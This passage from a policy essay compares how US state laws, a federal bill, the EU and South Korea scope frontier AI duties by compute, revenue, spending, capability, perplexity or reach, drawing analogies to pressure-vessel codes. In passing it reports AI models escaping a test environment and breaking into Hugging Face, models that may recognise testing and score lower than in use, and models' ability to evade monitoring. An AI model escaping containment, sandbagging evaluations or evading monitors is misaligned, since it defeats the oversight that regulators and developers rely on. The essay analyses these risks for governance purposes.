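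The committee's analysis offers no evidence that a developer with $300 million in revenue is safer than one with $600 million. The change reduced the number of companies with heavy duties, which seems to have been its purpose.

The test counts all revenue from the preceding calendar year, which can produce odd results. A start-up with $300 million in revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A supermarket chain that trained a single frontier model would become one immediately, even if it had never sold any AI.

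Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company cannot stay below the revenue threshold by setting up a small subsidiary to train its models. But an investor that puts billions into a start-up without gaining control of it is not an affiliate, so the investor's revenue does not count.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, used spending on compute instead of revenue. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Its duties applied only to a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

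The Act also covered distillation. If a developer spent more than $5 million on computing to distill a frontier model, the resulting smaller model also counted as a frontier model, even if its own training compute was far below 10^26. This addressed a gap that the EU left open when it excluded the large model's compute from the small model's total.

The clause mainly applied to smaller models from companies that also trained big ones. If a company had spent $20 million distilling another company's frontier model and had trained nothing else of the kind, the result would have been a frontier model, but the company would not have been a large developer, because its total spending on such models would have been below $100 million.

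Large developers would have faced stricter rules than in California. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, the 2025 text prohibited them from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendment brought the law close to California's. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York, like California, now uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model and revenue above $500 million to define a large frontier developer. If the new definition of a frontier model matches California's, the amendment also removed the distillation clause.

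Lawyers describe the amended New York law differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that New York still requires more than $100 million in compute costs, but that requirement probably comes from the 2025 text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the state laws with a federal draft, agrees with Davis Wright Tremaine that the states' money test is based on revenue and applies only to large frontier developers.

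New York's law still differs from California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also file details of their ownership with the state.

The move from compute cost to revenue substantially reduced some companies' duties. A start-up that spends $300 million of its investors' money on compute for one model and has hardly any customers would have been a large developer under the 2025 text. Under the amended law, it has only the lighter duties.

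### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of the main duties begin in 2028.

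One of those later duties is an annual audit, in which an independent third party hired by each large frontier developer checks the developer's compliance. California's legislators had removed an annual audit requirement from SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as having no counterpart in California or New York.

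The states use the same two numbers but attach different duties to them. This is easier for developers than state vessel laws are for tank makers, since the same argon tank can be exempt in Maine and covered in Arizona. A developer needs to work out its tier only once. It can then follow the strictest version of each duty in every state, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Tank makers similarly put the UM mark on tanks for states that do not require it.

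### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would add spending to the test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending totalled over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
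|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | more than 10^26 | any | any |
| Large frontier developer | more than 10^26 | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than 10^26 | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

As in the state laws, the figures include affiliates. The spending total covers developing, training, tuning, securing and evaluating AI, so it is broader than the compute cost in New York's 2025 text. Developers would recalculate both totals on the first day of each month. A fast-growing company would therefore reach the next tier sooner than under a test based on the previous calendar year, but it would then have 90 days before the new duties began.

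The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It defines these incidents more broadly than California does, including any loss of control over a model, while California counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

A large frontier developer would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, register with the department and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its framework. For a very large frontier developer, a federally licensed "independent verification organization" would also have to assess whether the framework itself was good enough, and report at least every six months. This difference resembles the one between categories II and III for European pressure vessels.

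Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends the money tests as a way to spare smaller companies. In a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, he says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" by tying coverage to substantial research investment. This is true of the frameworks and audits, but not of the bill's lowest tier, which depends on compute alone.

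His description fits an earlier version of the bill better. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that under a June 2026 discussion draft, even an ordinary frontier developer was covered only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The July bill moved that figure up to the middle tier and paired it with $1 billion in spending. The draft would not have covered a company with no revenue, but the bill would require that company to report its incidents.

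The bill has not become law. LegiScan's legislative record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and listed no further action as of early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, had been pressing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

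On 16 September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced an appeal to House leaders on AI. A day later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was therefore at best waiting for a floor vote, and there is no sign that it has had one since.

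Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggests that this change could bring a federal standard. A later bill could keep these tiers or use different ones.

### What revenue adds to compute

The heavier tiers in the state laws have two-part thresholds like the one in ASME's code, but use compute and revenue instead of pressure and width. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers add a third quantity, spending.

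Revenue, however, is a property of the developer rather than the model, so it can double without changing the model. Pressure and volume are both properties of the tank, and doubling either one raises its stored energy. None of the vessel rules described here exempts a tank because the company that built it is small.

Revenue roughly measures whether a company can afford to comply. Writing a framework and paying an auditor cost a small developer much the same as a big one, which is the reason Kaplow gives for exempting small firms from regulation. Revenue is also somewhat related to danger, because a company with more sales usually has more users, some of whom may misuse its models. But a model that is stolen or escapes from a test environment can do harm even if it has no paying customers.

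Revenue is a poor measure even of what a company in this industry can afford. A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations has probably spent well over $100 million on computing. If its revenue is small, the money came from investors, and writing a safety framework would cost little in comparison. The light tier in the state laws may therefore contain mostly well-funded laboratories that have not yet sold much, rather than the small businesses it was presumably meant for.

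The FRONTIER Act's spending test deals with part of this problem, because a laboratory that spends $1 billion can afford an auditor. But the bill weakens the test by also requiring revenue. A laboratory that spent $9 billion over three years and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with the same duties as one that spent $200 million. A similar gap in ASME's code exempts the 20-foot cylinder.

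### Two developers under each law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, shares the American laws' compute figure but not their revenue test. Its enforcement decree applies safety duties to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and be ready to respond to accidents. South Korea does use revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

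Suppose an established company with billions of dollars in annual revenue releases a new general-purpose model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same amount as Llama 3.1 405B. A start-up then releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the past three years, the start-up has had $60 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion on AI development. Both companies offer their models in every jurisdiction below.

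| Law | Established company, 3.8 × 10^25 | Start-up, 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | presumed to have systemic risk | presumed to have systemic risk |
| South Korea | below the threshold | safety duties, if the other conditions are met |
| California | no frontier duties | lighter duties |
| New York, 2025 text | no duties, unless distilled from a frontier model | full duties |
| New York, as amended | no frontier duties | lighter duties |
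| Illinois, from 2027 | no frontier duties | lighter duties, no audit |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | no frontier duties | middle tier, with a framework and annual audit |

The established company's model is at almost four times the EU compute threshold and 38 per cent of the American and South Korean one. In the EU, the company has the heaviest duties unless it rebuts the presumption. In the United States, its billions in revenue make no difference, because revenue counts only once a developer has passed 10^26 operations.

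If the company had distilled this model from a frontier model of its own that cost $200 million to train, New York's 2025 text would have applied its full duties to the smaller model too. At $2 per chip-hour, training the smaller model would cost about $62 million, far more than the $5 million threshold in the distillation clause.

The start-up's model was trained with more than five times as much compute as the established company's. The model exceeds the compute limit in California, New York and Illinois, but the start-up's revenue averages $20 million a year, 4 per cent of the $500 million limit. The start-up publishes a basic report for each model and reports any critical incidents. It does not have to write a safety framework or tell the public whether it has assessed the model for catastrophic risk.

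Under New York's 2025 text, the same start-up would have had every duty in the Act, because training its model would take about 162 million chip-hours on Meta's hardware. At the same price, that is roughly $325 million, more than three times the cost limit. The FRONTIER Act would also treat the start-up more strictly than the states do now, because its $60 million and $1.5 billion exceed the thresholds of $50 million and $1 billion.

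The start-up only just reaches the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Changing its finances, while leaving the model exactly as it is, gives these results:

| Developer of the same 2 × 10^26 model | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million revenue and $1.5 billion spending over three years | lighter duties | middle tier |
| $45 million revenue and $1.5 billion spending over three years | lighter duties | lowest tier |
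| no revenue and $9 billion spending over three years | lighter duties | lowest tier |
| $600 million revenue last year and $800 million spending over three years | heavier duties | lowest tier |

The last developer has a profitable business and trains its models cheaply. The states would require a framework from it, but the federal bill would not. Only the federal bill would require one from the original start-up, so neither approach is stricter overall.

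The developer with no revenue is the most troubling case. If it kept its model in-house and used it only for its own research, it would not have to publish a report, because the state laws and the federal bill require public reports when a developer deploys a model to others. It would still have to report critical incidents, but in California it would have to report losing control of the model only if someone died or was injured.

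## Scoping by measured capability, reach or developer instead of compute

A law could pick out the most dangerous AI models by something other than training compute. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars for advice on regulating advanced AI. The answer was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which compares four kinds of threshold:

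| Property of | Example | When the developer knows the number | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the developer | employees or revenue | before training | anyone with access to its accounts |
| the cost | training compute | roughly, before training | whoever runs the computers |
| the model | score on a test of finding software flaws | after training | anyone who can run the test |
| the impact | number of commercial users | after release | hard to say if anyone can download the model |

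Design pressure has two advantages that belong to different AI metrics in this table. It is a property of the product itself, like a model's test score. The maker also knows it before construction, much as a developer can estimate training compute before training.

Bommasani and colleagues accept training compute as an initial filter at most. They say that fairly authoritative ways of counting it exist, that developers can estimate it early, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. But they also say that models for text, images and sound use very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep making the threshold obsolete, and that compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Distillation, artificial training data and the shift towards inference compute add to these problems. Of the more than 60 comments the group received on its draft, all those that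 discussed compute thresholds acknowledged significant flaws, though some still called the thresholds necessary.

Erben and colleagues view compute more favourably. They call it the best proxy available before a model's release and say that other measures score worse. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of ability. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because picking out 20 models for a closer look is a kind of first filter.

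The California group mainly advises choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can use revenue or staff numbers. A law meant to prevent misuse should be based on what models can do, and one meant to address disruption to society should be based on how many people depend on them. By that standard, the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 suits the aim of protecting small companies but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

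### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a more thorough version of the developer test in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Regulation would focus on the large companies that build frontier AI instead of on individual models or their uses.

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 strengthened the case for scoping by developer. A rule that applies to the company would cover its security and internal experiments from the start, which would avoid much of the doubt about whether the law covers unreleased models. It would also matter less whether an updated model counts as a new one, which Erben and colleagues note is increasingly difficult to decide because of frequent updates, particularly OpenAI's.

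A company can also do much frontier work without training any model past a compute limit. Ten models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each total 9 × 10^26, but none of them is a frontier model under the American laws. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the state of the art. If McCandlish's figures include all the compute that California counts, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish even the basic report for most of that year's models.

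Bommasani and colleagues consider general developer-level thresholds undesirable because small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as head count. These thresholds can also cover a huge company from another industry even if it is only experimenting with AI.

These objections are convincing against staff numbers and total revenue, which are poor measures of a company's AI work. They are weaker against spending on AI development, one of the measures in the proposed FRONTIER Act. A supermarket chain that is only experimenting with AI would fall below a $1 billion spending threshold, and OpenAI would be well above it however few people it employed. But a small company could still build a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by distilling a bigger one. Any threshold based on the developer's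 size would miss that company unless it were set low enough to cover hundreds of harmless ones too.

Vessel law also regulates makers, but only after their products bring them into scope. In Europe, an outside body that approves a maker's quality system is assessing the company, but the vessel's pressure, volume and contents determine whether approval is needed, whatever the company's size. A similar division could suit AI. Rules on security, whistleblowers and internal use concern how a company operates, so a threshold based on the developer fits them well, while rules on what a particular model may do need a threshold based on some fact about the model.

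### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how much compute its training used. Several AI companies have adopted such thresholds voluntarily. Each company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it and applies stronger safeguards if the model has the ability or comes too close.

Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger protections against misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed this threshold, though it had not established that the model did. Using test results this way puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the EU's presumption does at 10^25 FLOP.

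By 2026 Anthropic was also tracking a broader measure. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short technical summary, explains that the company introduced the index in the safety-policy evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The index combines many tests into one score, using a method that examiners developed to compare people who had sat different papers. In its standard form, the method predicts a score like this:

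expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because models and tests share one scale, evaluators can estimate a new model's capability without giving it every test.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they are based on something much closer to the danger than compute is. They can catch a small model with a dangerous skill and leave out a large one without it. Outsiders can also repeat a test, whereas checking training compute requires monitoring the developer's computers. Other fields have precedents, such as the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product.

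### Test results as a legal trigger

A toy can be kept in a warehouse until its test results arrive, but an AI model may already be dangerous during training, because someone could steal it or it could break out of a test environment. Security duties that began only after a model failed a test would come too late in those cases. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about rules on handling training data, which a developer can hardly follow if it learns only after training that they apply.

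Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. MMLU tests academic subjects with multiple-choice questions, and guessing scores 25 per cent. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the best scores from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 for GPT-4, 88.7 for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 per cent without having seen the answer key. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

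If a legislature had set its threshold at 90 per cent on MMLU, the law would have covered GPT-4.1 but not GPT-4o. Their scores differ by 1.5 points, and more than 6 per cent of the test's questions are faulty. The formula above shows why score differences shrink as a test becomes too easy for the models. If a is 1, a one-point gain in capability raises the expected score from 50 to 73 per cent when the test is well matched to the model, but only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent when the test is much too easy.

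An index like ECI eases this problem because evaluators can add harder tests and keep the same scale. But the legal threshold would then depend on statistical choices that most legislators could not check, and each new batch of tests could shift the scores of models near the threshold.

A model's measured capability also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. A model that succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time, so whether it "can" do the task depends on how many attempts the law allows. It also depends on how long the model has to reason and what software it may use, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A statute could fix all of these conditions, but an attacker would not have to keep to them, and better tools will appear after the test.

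A model, unlike a pressure vessel, may recognise that it is being tested. In an essay of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that coming models would be more aware of when they are being evaluated, and that today's main methods of checking their alignment would get worse (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model that behaves differently under test could score below a threshold that it would exceed in use. The developer might also prefer a low score and could get one by testing half-heartedly.

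Independent testers would help with this. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the work of government institutes in the United States and Britain could show which evaluations to trust. They also warn, citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, that a law may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it.

Vessel codes require a test of the finished vessel, usually by filling it with water and raising the pressure. The test determines whether the vessel passes, but its design pressure has already determined which rules it must meet. Capability tests also seem better suited to checking the finished product than to setting scope, and Heim and Koessler give them that later role. If capability tests were the only scope threshold, developers would be unsure of their duties until training was finished.

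### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

One measure of a model's ability comes closer to design pressure, because developers can predict it fairly well from smaller training runs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and evaluators record the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. They then calculate:

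loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Lower values of both are better. The measurement comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures and argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about two, as though the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

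He also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is developing a successor to the tools that now monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman argued that the rules have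 to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

Constantin also points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the limit can't have any effect until it has a number.

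An advantage of perplexity over compute is that it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

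### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and learns from feedback on the results.

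凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures that he used, with capability scores from Anthropic's own evaluations. The last two columns of this table apply two hypothetical limits to them, one on the capability score and one on loss:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Limit at a score of 140 | Loss limit between GPT-4.5 and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 | allowed | allowed |
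| GPT-4.5 | lower | 137 | allowed | stopped |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 | stopped | allowed |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 | stopped | allowed |

The loss limit stops GPT-4.5 but allows both models that score higher. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that time came from outside pretraining. The scores have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes perplexity more informative now than it would have been in 2024.

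Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure by training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. For example, a developer might move some of the learning from text into the second stage, after the loss is measured. Design pressure is harder to game because a maker who declares 10 bar instead of 20 has to sell a vessel that its owner may run at no more than 10.

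Kaplan also worries that a limit counting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic, his employer, has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the scores he cites are for OpenAI's models and the argument does not depend on trusting Anthropic's motives.

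Comparing companies' models would be difficult even without any gaming. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the perplexity per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50. The second model would appear to be far past a limit that the first had only just reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided that everyone used the same passages and nobody had trained on them.

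The speed of progress outside pretraining is a more serious problem. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading private models, which Ivanov regards as far from certain, a strict cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a large effect, but developers would keep approaching the danger the cap was meant to hold off.

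These errors are serious under OpenAI's proposal because a developer that crosses the threshold must stop work. Perplexity could more reasonably be used alongside training compute as an early filter. GPT-4.5's developer would then only have had to notify a regulator.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should not use frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger ones for a period after training a new model. All three measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but they are harder for an outsider to reproduce.

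### Reach

A model's reach is how widely people and businesses use it, and it is one of the EU's criteria for designating models below the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to it, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users. Neither figure triggers new duties automatically, because the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

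The case for counting users is that a fault in a widely used model affects many people at once. If 10,000 companies use the same model to screen job applicants, a bias in that model affects applicants at all of them. EU law applies the same reasoning to online platforms and search engines, which face greater scrutiny once they reach 45 million monthly users. Alaska's vessel law similarly withholds the 15 psi exemption from places of public assembly.

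The number of business users can still be a poor measure of a model's reach. A software company that builds the model into an app for a million customers may count as one business user, while 10,000 small shops that use it to write advertisements reach the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the type of use matters as well as the amount, especially in fields such as employment, health and criminal justice.

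The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has commissioned work on these questions. Alongside the compute study by Erben and colleagues, its collection contains *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* and *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*. Both are meant to help the Commission apply the Act's criteria other than compute. The collection's editors caution that many of the problems it covers still have no widely accepted solution.

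Reach is the last of these numbers that a developer learns, and for some models nobody learns it. If anyone can download a model, its developer may have no record of who runs it, so regulators would need another way to monitor the market. A user count also suits harms that grow with use much better than harms that one person could cause with a single copy. The count is zero for a model that stays inside the company. According to 机器之心, the figures Anthropic released in December include three unreleased models, and the one from November scores well above the strongest model available to Anthropic's customers.

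## How closely each number tracks the danger

The harm from a pressure vessel depends on how much energy a burst would release, how likely a burst is, and who is nearby. Pressure, volume and contents determine the energy, but an inspector can learn little from them about the chance of a burst or the people at risk.

Training compute is less directly tied to harm than a vessel's size and pressure are. More compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, models that predict text better are generally more capable, and more capable models can generally do more damage. Each step has exceptions, and the evidence for the last step is by far the weakest.

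### What pressure and volume leave out

Two argon tanks with the same pressure and volume store the same energy, even if one is new and the other has been rusting for twenty years. The chance of a burst depends on weld quality, corrosion, and whether the steel turns brittle in the cold. Vessel codes address these with other requirements, such as tougher steel for low temperatures, extra wall thickness where the maker expects corrosion, and a pressure test. *Pressure Vessels*, a handbook on ASME's code, notes that even two identical new vessels can fare very differently depending on who maintains them.

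Many deaerators, the vessels that remove dissolved gases from boiler water, have cracked even though makers built nearly all of them to ASME's code. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, the cracks were mostly at welds that had not been heat-treated. The only design or operating factor that correlated with cracking was water hammer, the shock when moving water stops suddenly, so size and pressure apparently did not help predict which vessels would crack.

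Bad welds do not always make a vessel dangerous. McDonald and Loo-Morrey (2025), in *Market Surveillance*, examined sixteen models of portable air compressor for Britain's workplace safety regulator. The welding on every one fell short of the relevant standard. They then burst ten of the tanks, focusing on the worst-made, and the weakest failed at 61 bar, about six times the typical working pressure. They therefore found no sign of immediate danger, but they tested only one compressor of each type. They also warned that badly placed drain valves on some tanks could trap water and let the wall corrode.

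Two of the sixteen were below the 250 bar-litres at which British users need a written scheme of examination. One held 24 litres at 10 bar, the same as the argon vessel discussed earlier. Its welds were also substandard, and its owner does not need a written scheme for the examinations that would reveal corrosion.

### Accidents with exempt vessels

American accident statistics contain little information about exempt vessels. The National Board collected its figures for 1992 to 2001 from the authorities that enforce vessel laws and from insurers that carry out inspections, according to FMLink's *Boiler and pressure vessel injuries increase sharply, says report*. Neither group has much reason to visit exempt vessels, so the figures probably leave out most accidents involving them.

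The National Board counted 2,686 boiler and pressure vessel accidents in 2000. Bulk Transporter's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Post Increase* reports that the main cause was operator error or poor maintenance. Faulty design or fabrication caused one death, burner failures caused seven, and six more deaths were unexplained. Either construction rules matter less than maintenance, or they work so well that covered vessels rarely fail because of faulty design or fabrication. Comparing covered vessels with exempt ones could help settle the question, but these figures do not allow that comparison.

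The best evidence on small vessels concerns whipped-cream siphons, hand-held kitchen dispensers that use compressed gas. France's consumer protection authority, DGCCRF (2020), says that siphons fall in the lowest European class (50 bar-litres or less) and need only sound engineering practice, but that they are not low-risk products. A half-litre container at 10 bar comes to 5 bar-litres. If full of air, it stores about 680 joules, about half the energy at which NIST's neutron laboratory begins to require formal approval.

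Yet in June 2017 the DGCCRF (2017) strongly suspected that a siphon had killed a woman. Several models had caused serious accidents at home since 2010, some on first use and others after years of use. WISH-TV's *Fitness blogger dies after reportedly being hit in chest* cites a French consumer magazine's count of up to 60 accidents.

An official investigation in 2011 found that the siphons then on sale were particularly badly designed or made, according to a government reply published by France's National Assembly. Better products followed, but the older siphons were still causing accidents.

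Nobody can calculate an accident rate from the 60 accidents without knowing how many siphons people own. The cases do show that a vessel far below the European limit can do serious harm if it is badly made and someone is holding it. The directive's full requirements apply to pressure cookers and divers' air bottles of any size, but not to siphons.

*Risk control for small pressure vessels*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes a similar lack of evidence about how espresso machines, bench-top autoclaves and model steam engines might fail. To find out, researchers deliberately over-pressurised a sample. They found that overheating or excess pressure could make a vessel explode, throwing out fragments and scalding steam, but judged this unlikely if the safety controls worked.

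Low-pressure vessels can also be dangerous because of what they contain. In 2021 a leak from a vessel at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, formed a vapour cloud that exploded. CSB's *Fatal Vessel Leak, Vapor Cloud Explosion, and Fire at Yenkin-Majestic Resin Plant* (2023) lists the mechanical integrity of low-pressure vessels among the safety issues. The explosion's energy came from burning vapour, and neither of ASME's two limits depends on whether a vessel's contents can burn.

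### From compute to prediction error

The link between compute and prediction error is the best established of the three for AI. Researchers measure the error as loss, the logarithm of perplexity. A standard scaling law relates loss to the model's size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. Researchers estimate *E* and the other constants from existing models. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so a developer that uses more compute can increase *N*, *D* or both, which lowers the loss.

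In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of this law to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute spanned more than eight orders of magnitude. They added terms for improving algorithms and generally left out *E*, which they could not estimate reliably from their data. Their predictions for results held back from the fitting had an R² of about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Those predictions used each model's size, data and publication date, so compute alone would have been less accurate. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in loss to greater scale and the rest to better algorithms.

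*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests that scaling laws also hold for models with only a few million parameters, provided that the training is rigorously tuned. It advises care in extrapolating from such small models to large ones.

### From prediction error to ability

Compute predicts average scores across many tasks better than scores on any one task. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used smaller models to predict the results of models trained with ten times as much compute. Its predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a group of hard tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

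The pattern is even less regular for single questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) compared models from the same family and found that scores rose with compute on some questions, fell with it on others, and were unrelated to it on still others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing attempts to predict task performance from loss and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

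This is awkward for regulation, because the abilities that most worry legislators are specific, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can guess its average score fairly well, but can guess its skill in virology much less accurately.

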